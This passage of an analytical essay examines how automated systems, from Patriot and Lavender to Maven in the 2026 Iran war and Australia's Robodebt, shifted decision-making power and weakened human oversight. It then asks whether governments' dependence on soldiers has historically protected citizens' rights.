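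The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a war with heavy missile attacks, but Iraq launched few missiles, while the invading forces flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine real ones, so almost a third of the missiles on their screens would be friendly aircraft. Two of the eleven targets that the batteries actually fired at were friendly, which is a lower share but still a high one.

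John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army since its early years, blamed the Army more than the crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that the Army had automated the system without working out what people would still need to do, and had kept training crews with routine drills. Tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the Army did not fix the problem or teach operators about it. In his view, supervising an automated system takes more expertise than the Army had assumed.

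Better training would have helped, but only up to a point. The crew had a minute to decide because the supposed attack was so fast, and no change in the Army's procedures could have given them much longer. If the Tornado really had been a missile, a crew that waited for confirmation might have died.

### Lavender in Gaza

Air defence systems can complete an attack without a person, but *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) points out that they do so within narrow limits that people set in advance. Targeting software is involved earlier, in choosing whom or what to attack.

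For *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the army used software called Lavender to score almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and from then on didn't require anyone to examine the evidence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

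At that rate, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. If the 90 per cent accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it weren't militants. The officers said that the software confused militants with police, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name, so checking that a target was male would have caught few of these errors. If their account is accurate, the reviewer had the authority to reject a target but almost no information that would give him a reason to.

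The Israeli army denied much of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently. No public inquiry has tested either account against the army's records, and the officers can't show how common the 20-second check was.

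They also described rules that would have killed many civilians even if the target list had contained no errors. They said the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and often attacked such men at home because they were easier to find there. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said its forces had followed the law.

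### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System is the main software to come out of Project Maven. According to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, the first public statement that the system's algorithms had supported particular US strikes came in February 2024, after American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the software combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and puts a yellow box around anything that may be a target. A user can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order a strike and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

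The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that American forces, with help from Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Vision of Humanity attributes the figure of 1,000 to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

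The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the Maven system suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside the system. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

It is harder to establish how long those humans had to review the targets. Neither Centcom nor any major news outlet seems to have published how many people reviewed them. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the Army corps that ran the exercises, claimed a smaller reduction, to one-tenth of the people once needed to plan a campaign as large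 as the Iraq war, according to Hvylya, which was relaying The Economist. Neither figure is a count of staff in the war with Iran.

Without that number, nobody can calculate an average review time. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) divides a day by about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each. The same division gives 86 seconds each for the 1,000 targets of the first day. But both figures assume that people considered the targets one at a time, and only on the day of the attack.

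The estimated review time per target changes greatly under other assumptions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that people normally recheck pre-planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If each reviewer works for 24 hours over two days and one reviewer checks each target, 20 reviewers could spend about 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and 200 reviewers could spend nearly five hours on each.

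The commander who approves targets might have much less time for each one than the analysts who study them. The Washington Post reports that a three-star officer usually gives the approval. If a single officer had approved all 1,000 targets in 24 working hours, she would have had 86 seconds for each, no matter how many analysts had studied them first. She could have had more time by starting weeks earlier or delegating some of the approvals, but there is no public record of what Centcom's commanders did.

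### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian officials put the death toll at 175 or more.

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported that Centcom officers had prepared the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. The building had once been part of the naval base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. Investigators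 considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought it unlikely. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, and he argued that a closer look at satellite images, or just an internet search, could have prevented the attack.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a program not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Target vetting, a separate procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it remains unclear whether anyone started it for this building. In July, three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored warnings that the intelligence was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school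 strike, report reveals* (2026).

Bloomberg later reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

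These accounts are compatible. If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven would do it, their trust in the software contributed to the deaths even if the software worked as its makers intended. This would be an error of omission, the kind that the experiment with aircraft couldn't detect. The revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg News obtained, warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

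But the public evidence for over-reliance is an anonymous account of a report that the Pentagon hasn't released. Associated Press (2026) found no final official explanation more than 120 days after the attack, and in mid-October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still ongoing. None of these reports shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the building hadn't already been on a target list. Arquilla's statement that the strike "was blamed on AI's use of old data" therefore goes further than the investigation's reported findings.

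### Where the pressure came from

| Case | What the software did | Time for the decision | Source of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Tracked an airliner correctly | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | A supposed attack on the ship |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Classified an aircraft as a missile | About 1 minute | A supposed attack on the battery |
| Lavender | Reportedly scored people as suspected militants | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | The army's own procedure |
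| Maven and Minab | Ranked and displayed targets, but may not have proposed the school | Unknown | The plan for a large opening attack |

Both air defence crews believed that a weapon might hit them within minutes. The men on Lavender's list were often at home with their families, and the building in Minab had stood in the same place for years. In the Lavender and Minab cases, time was short mostly because commanders wanted to hit so many targets. In the Iran campaign, striking quickly reduced Iran's ability to strike back. That was a good reason to attack missile launchers within hours, but a weak reason to attack a building on an old list before anybody had looked at a recent picture of it.

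Imagining different orders with the same software helps separate the effects of the two. If the Israeli army had required an hour of research on every name and forbidden strikes on family homes, its officers could have used the same scores and still refused many attacks. If Centcom had made vetting compulsory, it could have used the same version of Maven and would probably have spared the school. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault cut the time available to finalise targets. ProPublica reports that Centcom had also reduced its civilian protection team from ten people to one, before restoring a handful of posts for the war. Superiors made these decisions, which removed chances to object.

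The same orders would have done less harm without the software. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that Israel had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a newer system produced 100 in a day. With 50 targets a year, the army would not have needed to check each one in 20 seconds, and a rule that accepted 20 civilian deaths per strike would have killed far fewer people. The army's rules and its software made each other's effects worse, so it would be misleading to assign each a percentage of the blame.

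The desire for fast, calculable war is also older than AI. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) describe how the US Air Force used computers and sensors hidden in the jungles of Laos to attack North Vietnamese supply lines, with modest success at best. They argue that armed forces keep confusing efficiency with achieving their aims, and that software strengthens their preference for efficiency. This supports critics who say that institutions decide how much choice people keep, but if armies already value speed too highly, they are likely to use any time that software saves for more strikes instead of more thought.

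In British targeting, Summers explains, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it is a good idea. A lawful strike might still anger an ally or lose the cooperation of local people. Software can speed up the search for launchers without speeding up this discussion, so commanders who work at the software's pace could easily leave it out.

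The wish for more strikes played a smaller part in the two air defence cases. On the Vincennes, a better display of altitude or a calmer crew might have saved the airliner without any new rule. The Patriot crew needed better training and a working link to other units. In the F/A-18 case, the machine removed a choice more directly, because it fired after an order that people had understood as preparation. A clear warning that the launchers were in automatic mode would have let them choose whether to fire.

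The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 lost agency in another way. The analyst judged correctly and recorded the finding, but the record never reached the people choosing targets. An old database caused this loss, and more automation, such as checking every target against public maps, might have prevented it. Meanwhile, the leaders who ordered the assault could do more than their predecessors, since CSIS says that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Power therefore seems to have moved up the chain of command, as critics of the disempowerment claim who blame institutions would expect. But the analysts and reviewers lower down did lose influence, as the claim predicts.

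### The missing comparison

The record is made up of disasters, which investigators look at closely, so it can't show how often people refused a machine's bad advice. If an officer removed a clinic from Maven's target list in time, the public probably never heard of it. A fair assessment would also need to count those refusals and compare them with what happens when officers choose targets without the software.

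In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The staff who assumed in 2026 that Maven would flag old intelligence apparently made roughly the same mistake, relying on software instead of the CIA. So Minab alone can't show that software makes people check less, because planners also skipped checks when they relied on other people.

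A comparison would also have to include both the rate and the number of mistakes. Suppose a staff without targeting software hits 100 targets a day and two of them are mistakes, while a staff with software hits 1,000 and ten are mistakes. The software has halved the error rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but there are five times as many mistaken strikes each day. Software could therefore make targeting more accurate and still lead to more harm. The real figures for Iran aren't public, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

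Other recent campaigns don't provide the missing comparison. Airwars found only one with a similar pace, the start of Israel's war with Hezbollah in September 2024, when the Israeli army said it hit 1,600 targets in 24 hours. But Israel had targeting software then too, and it was fighting a different enemy under different rules. Even if that campaign's error rate were public, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the software.

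Counting refusals alone wouldn't show how much choice reviewers had either. If they reject one target in 1,000, they may be approving targets without looking, or analysts may have already removed the bad ones. An army could distinguish these explanations by giving the same 200 target files to two groups of trained officers, one with the software and one without. Twenty files would contain a mistake that a careful reader could find, such as a school listed in the database as a barracks. Half of each group would have five minutes per file and the other half one minute. If officers with the software missed more mistakes at both speeds, the machine would be reducing their ability to choose. If they missed more only when hurried, the army could restore much of that ability by giving them more time.

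## What happened when governments automated decisions about citizens

Governments have automated decisions about grants, fines and benefits since the 1960s. Mistakes in civil administration are easier to trace than mistakes in targeting, because a person who receives a wrong fine or tax bill knows about it and can complain. After the worst failures, courts and public inquiries established who could have stopped them and why nobody did.

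### From the official to the designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch student grants changed. Officials once had great freedom to decide who received a grant and how much. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned them or their deans. Some used this freedom badly. Officials decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

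Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s they mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a 1986 law specified in detail how to assess applications, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

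Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing. Under the system introduced that year, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. The new law did not allow a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion had moved to the people who turned the law into software. These designers had to define vague terms and choose which databases to connect. They built into the grants system an interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Their error applied to every student, rather than only to the cases a single official would have handled.

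Suppose a student's father earns a good salary but refuses to support her. An official could once have phoned her college, believed her and raised her grant. If the new form has no box for an unwilling parent, the clerk can't make an exception and the student can't persuade him to. Both have lost some freedom to act, and the designer who left out the box has probably never met either of them. The student can still object formally, but only if she knows how, and she may need the money before anyone answers. Automation can also help a student, for example if an official would have given her less because she could sew.

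Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, *Digital discretion*, suggests that moving discretion into software can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Automating only part of a decision may be the worst arrangement. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred when it supported only part, because officials relied on it too heavily for the rest.

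### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division rather than AI. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the Department of Human Services developed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to 2010, and a minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the result with what people had reported. *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who reported to the commission, points out that this method assumed stable earnings all year, which few students or casual workers have.

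Suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. The software averages her $20,800 in earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives $800 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was overpaid $250 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed and bills her for $3,250, although she owes nothing.

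Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. By early 2017 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the debt notices went out without human oversight. Officers could no longer check the figure before it became a debt, so people had to prove the average wrong themselves, by finding payslips that were sometimes years old.

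The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, or almost nine in ten. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims, but that figure comes from the party that was in opposition when the scheme ran.

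Several people could have stopped the scheme before it began. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to ministers left out that advice. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who concluded that the head of the department knew the proposal was misleading and "chose to stay silent". Holmes also described how far public servants would go to help ministers find savings, and found dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis.

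Citizens who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme survived several official inquiries and many tribunal decisions against income averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at the level that heard these appeals, and each decision bound the department only in that case. The department could accept a loss, cancel that person's debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. A successful appeal could therefore restore one person's choice without changing the system.

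The scheme ended after legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no legal basis for a debt raised by averaging. A class action followed, and the claimants reopened their settlement after the commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 the court approved a further $548.5 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which exceeds the debts it had unlawfully claimed.

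Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015, so the faulty method predated the software. But at 20,000 reviews a year, they would have needed more than 21 years to reach 433,000 people. Ministers and senior officials decided to do without the checks, and automation then spread what had been an occasional error across the country.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, where the government paid much of parents' childcare costs in advance, software had more influence over who came under suspicion. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score parents' applications for the risk of error or fraud, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation for a score, so they had little basis for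 judging whether it was right.

The punishment came from a legal rule. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, the tax authority demanded the whole benefit back. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and a mother can prove payments of only €9,800. If the rule were applied proportionally, she would be entitled to €8,820 and would have to return €180. The tax authority would have demanded all €9,000.

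Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The model selected only some of these parents. Fraud investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies, and in 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used a single agency.

Officials said the law left them no choice. It had no hardship clause, which would have let them depart from a rule when the result was plainly unjust. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses for automated agencies in 2002. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, but in October 2019 it ruled that the law allowed proportional repayment. On that reading, both the court and the tax authority had always had some discretion.

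Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that it had wronged the 300 families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her memo. Like the analyst who recorded that the building in Minab was a school, she was right but did not change the outcome. The parents' lawyer, journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and two persistent members of parliament eventually forced the matter into the open. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed ministers, parliament and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month.

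The law, and the political demand for toughness on fraud, caused most of the harm. Under a proportional rule, the mother in the example would have lost €180, even with the same model. Without the model, officials applying the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined many of the parents they happened to check. But the model affected which parents were harmed, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

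### How officials respond to advice

The officials who checked high-scoring applications might have deferred to the model or already agreed with it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments in 2023 that help distinguish these explanations. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction that one teacher would perform poorly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had.

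The 605 citizens in the first experiment and the 904 in the second followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the second, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they showed no selective adherence. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants differ from other citizens in many ways, and no comparable group took the test before the scandal.

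These results count against the idea that officials give up their judgement to a machine simply because it is a machine. They don't show that people judge advice well, since participants might have relied too much on both the algorithm and the expert.

*Just like I thought* similarly found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these could catch a faulty recommendation that struck them as odd, but they would be much less likely to catch one that matched their prejudices, and might reject a fair one that didn't.

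### Oversight that makes a bad system look safe

Many governments respond to such risks by requiring a person to oversee the software. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that require this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can get around that restriction by having an employee click on each result. Fourteen stress human discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, a weakness Green also sees in the standard of meaningful human control over weapons.

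Green argues that people are poor at knowing when to overrule an algorithm. Police in London judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white ones with the same risk score. But in one case from Green's own sources, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. Whether an override is a mistake can also depend on the decision's purpose. A judge who detains more people may be giving more weight to public safety than the algorithm does, though that wouldn't excuse the racial difference.

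Green also objects on political grounds that requiring human oversight can make a flawed system acceptable to the public and then shift blame to the person with the least power over it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an obviously false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds that the chief and the suppliers, who chose to use the system, were more responsible than the detective.

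The Dutch scandal fits this argument well, because officials reviewed the model's selections and the discrimination still continued. Robodebt fits it less well, because restoring the old checks would have prevented many false debts. An officer who phoned the student's employer would have learned when she had worked. But the officer could not have made the method lawful, because that required authority over the whole scheme.

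Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to submit the justification for public review and approval. The British government did part of this in 2025 with Consult, an AI tool that sorts the public's answers to government consultations. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which drew more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures. The software proposed themes, officials corrected them, and the software assigned responses to them. Officials also checked every response by hand. The British government reported that the officials and the software agreed most of the time, and that the differences hardly affected the ranking of themes.

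Nobody loses a benefit if Consult makes a mistake, and the comparison with human readers is the kind of evidence Green asks for. But an accurate ranking mainly protects opinions that many people share. If one nurse notices that a draft rule would accidentally ban a medical treatment, her answer matters even though it doesn't change the ranking, and an official has to read it to act on it. The British government hopes the software will save about 75,000 days of work a year, but checking every response uses up the time saved, so officials will have to check less as they use it more.

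### Undoing a decision

Both governments could stop their benefit schemes fairly easily once they accepted that they had to, but they took years to accept it. Robodebt ran for more than four years after government lawyers warned about it, and Dutch parents faced the all-or-nothing rule for about a decade. Reversing the decisions repaired only some of the damage. Governments can cancel debts and return money, but Dutch parents had lost homes and jobs, and the Australian commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Dutch government also had to hire caseworkers to assess each family, and many parents were still waiting years later.

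The people who won these reversals mostly had little of the leverage that comes from being needed. The state could have managed without most benefit claimants' taxes or service, yet they succeeded through courts, newspapers and parliament. This is some evidence that institutions can protect people a government doesn't depend on, at least in a democracy where many other citizens still have that leverage.

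Military decisions lack much of what made these reversals possible. The Australian student could compare the sum in her letter with her payslips, and lawyers who saw hundreds of similar debt notices could recognise a pattern. A man on a targeting list is not notified, and his relatives may never learn whether software selected him. Armies also classify their target files, which keeps outside lawyers from looking for patterns across cases.

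A person who receives a debt notice has weeks to reply, but a strike can follow its approval within minutes. Even when an army could wait, as it often could before attacking a fixed building, the people inside couldn't object without knowing about the plan. Survivors are usually foreigners who can't vote against the government responsible, and its courts may refuse to hear them. Cancelling a targeting program as completely as Australia cancelled Robodebt wouldn't give the people it killed a chance to appeal. Any comparable protection has to come before the strike, from someone inside the army who can see the evidence and has the authority to stop the attack.

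## Whether dependence on soldiers has protected citizens

A soldier who can stop an unlawful attack abroad may also be able to protect citizens from their own government. The political form of the disempowerment claim assumes that soldiers have protected citizens often enough to matter, by refusing to fire on crowds or by gaining rights in return for their service. If soldiers rarely did either, citizens would lose little when machines replaced soldiers.

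### Mass armies and the right to vote

States have raised armies of millions only during a fairly short period of history. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 country-years of war (one country in one year). During wars in the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, these states had on average less than 2 per cent of their people in the armed forces. In the twentieth century the average was 3.4 per cent.

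Their main explanation is the railway. Before railways, soldiers could march to battle, but their food had to come by wagon or from nearby farms, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Wartime armies were on average about 2 million larger after 1859, when France first made significant military use of railways. After 1970, as missiles became more precise, the share of people in the armed forces fell back to roughly its earlier level. The French Revolution, which many scholars treat as the start of the mass army, made no measurable difference across the 13 powers.

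The later fall is less certain, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970. Onorato and colleagues were also explaining the size of armies, not whether soldiers won rights. But their dates can help test whether rulers granted rights because they needed huge armies. If they did, most of the gains should have come during the railway age, and rights should have become less secure after 1970. Instead, dozens of countries became democracies in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and went on holding elections. Defenders of the political argument can reply that these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, but they would then be conceding that citizens could have rights without leverage as soldiers.

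Governments may also find it easier to raise armies from people who already have political rights. Onorato and colleagues estimate that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states did.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested the link with voting more directly in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*. They studied countries where some men still couldn't vote, from 1817 onwards, and counted 47 cases in which a government extended the vote to more social classes of men. The table gives their estimates of the yearly chance of such an extension.

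| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| **No conscription** | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| **Conscription** | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If these chances stayed the same from year to year, a country would have about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote during a four-year war if it had conscription, and about a 6 per cent chance if it did not. With only 47 extensions in the data, a few unusual wars could change the estimates considerably, though the pattern held in several checks. Conscription had no similar link with votes for women, whom these states did not conscript in large numbers. This makes it less likely that a general trend towards wider voting explains the result.

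Governments might have extended the vote in return for military service or because they feared armed men. The danger to a government should be greatest just after a war, when soldiers have come home but not yet disbanded. Ingesson and colleagues found no increase in transitions to democracy at that point, so they favour the first explanation. This is good evidence for the kind of bargain Tilly described, but the bargain was narrow, because conscription made countries no more likely to become democratic in other ways, such as by making the government answer to an elected parliament. The German Empire gave men over 25 the vote in 1871, after the war with France, but their parliament could not dismiss the chancellor.

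A ruling class could also pay soldiers in money or land. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) uses a mathematical model to explain why rulers might offer the vote instead. In the model, conscripts fight hard only if they expect a reward. The rulers can promise them a share of the country's income, but may break the promise once peace returns. Giving conscripts the vote makes the reward more secure, because the new voters can set taxes themselves.

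The model predicts that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, rulers would rather risk defeat than make concessions. If it is very large, they expect to need the soldiers again, so the soldiers can trust a promise of money. When the threat is moderate, rulers want soldiers to fight but can't make a believable promise without giving up power. Ticchi and Vindigni support this with historical examples rather than a statistical test. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, the Prussian government abolished serfdom and built a mass army but made only marginal political reforms.

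In the model, democracy lasts once the rulers have granted it. The model can therefore explain how soldiers might win the vote, but it can't show whether citizens would keep the vote after an automated army ended the government's need for soldiers.

### Conscripts who served dictators

Many governments have oppressed their people despite needing them as soldiers. Eritrea keeps conscripts in national service for years without a fixed end, and North Korea has one of the largest armies in the world for its population. Costa Rica, by contrast, abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. India has had a volunteer army and votes for all adults since it became a republic. These countries are too few and too different to settle whether dependence on soldiers tends to protect citizens, but they show that dependence on a mass army is neither necessary nor sufficient for political rights.

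Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription protects democracy, although some people expect ordinary citizens in uniform to refuse to take part in a coup. Argentina had conscription when its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts took part in the Chilean coup of 1973. Conscripts may support a coup, or may be unable to organise a refusal in an army run by career officers. French conscripts in Algeria helped defeat their generals' revolt against President de Gaulle in 1961, but Ingesson and colleagues regard that as an exception.

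Soldiers have also been a common threat to democracy. According to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization*, military coups ended more than 61 per cent of the democracies that collapsed between 1789 and 2008. A government that depends on soldiers gives leverage first to their officers, who have often used it against voters. Replacing soldiers with machines might therefore remove one danger to democracy but create another from whoever controls the machines.

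### When soldiers won't fire on a crowd

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from uprisings. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. They found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people, including friends and relatives of soldiers and police, which makes the soldiers and police less willing to attack.

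In a 2008 article, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This figure makes sense only as a ratio of odds, because 46 times any success rate above 2.2 per cent would exceed 100 per cent. On that reading, defections would raise a campaign's chance of success from, say, 25 per cent to 94 per cent.

The defections themselves probably do not account for all of this large effect. Many soldiers change sides because they expect the government to fall, so the expected outcome leads to the defection. Other causes, such as an economic collapse that leaves soldiers and citizens unpaid, may produce both the defections and the government's fall.

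Critics including Fabrice Lehoucq and Alexei Anisin have argued that the data leave out some campaigns and count others as nonviolent even though crowds rioted. These objections mainly concern whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, but the missing campaigns could also make soldiers look more willing to refuse orders than they are. If loyal soldiers crush a protest on its first day, it may never grow large enough to enter the data.

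Chenoweth reported in 2020, using a larger set of campaigns, that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Governments had become better at resisting peaceful protest before any of them had machines that could replace their police. Surveillance software may have helped them, but Chenoweth also pointed to the campaigns' smaller size and their overreliance on street demonstrations.

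A soldier's refusal may not protect anyone if the government has others who will obey. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government removed and imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the order. Like the president in the earlier calculation, who needed only 80 out of 100 soldiers, it had more than it needed. Bahrain's rulers relied on security forces that included many foreign recruits, and during the 2011 uprising they brought in troops from Saudi Arabia and its neighbours. The protests failed even though an unusually large share of the population took part.

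In Egypt, the army declined to fire on the crowds that brought down President Mubarak in 2011. Two years later, after the army had overthrown his elected successor, security forces killed at least 817 people in a single day while clearing a protest camp in Cairo, according to Human Rights Watch. Egypt had conscription both times, and the difference depended more on who was protesting and what the generals wanted.

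Defections have therefore protected some citizens, especially when a movement was large and had supporters among soldiers' families. Unpopular minorities could count on much less protection, and for them a machine that reliably obeyed a court might be safer than a soldier who shared the majority's hostility. But replacing soldiers with machines that reliably obeyed the president would remove even the occasional protection that large movements have had.

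### The cost of war and the decision to fight

Kant expected people to hesitate about wars they would have to fight, and surveys suggest that they do. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky reported in 2011 that Americans in a survey experiment were less willing to support a war if it involved conscription, and that self-interest explained much of the difference. In experiments by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, people supported drone attacks more than attacks with ground troops.

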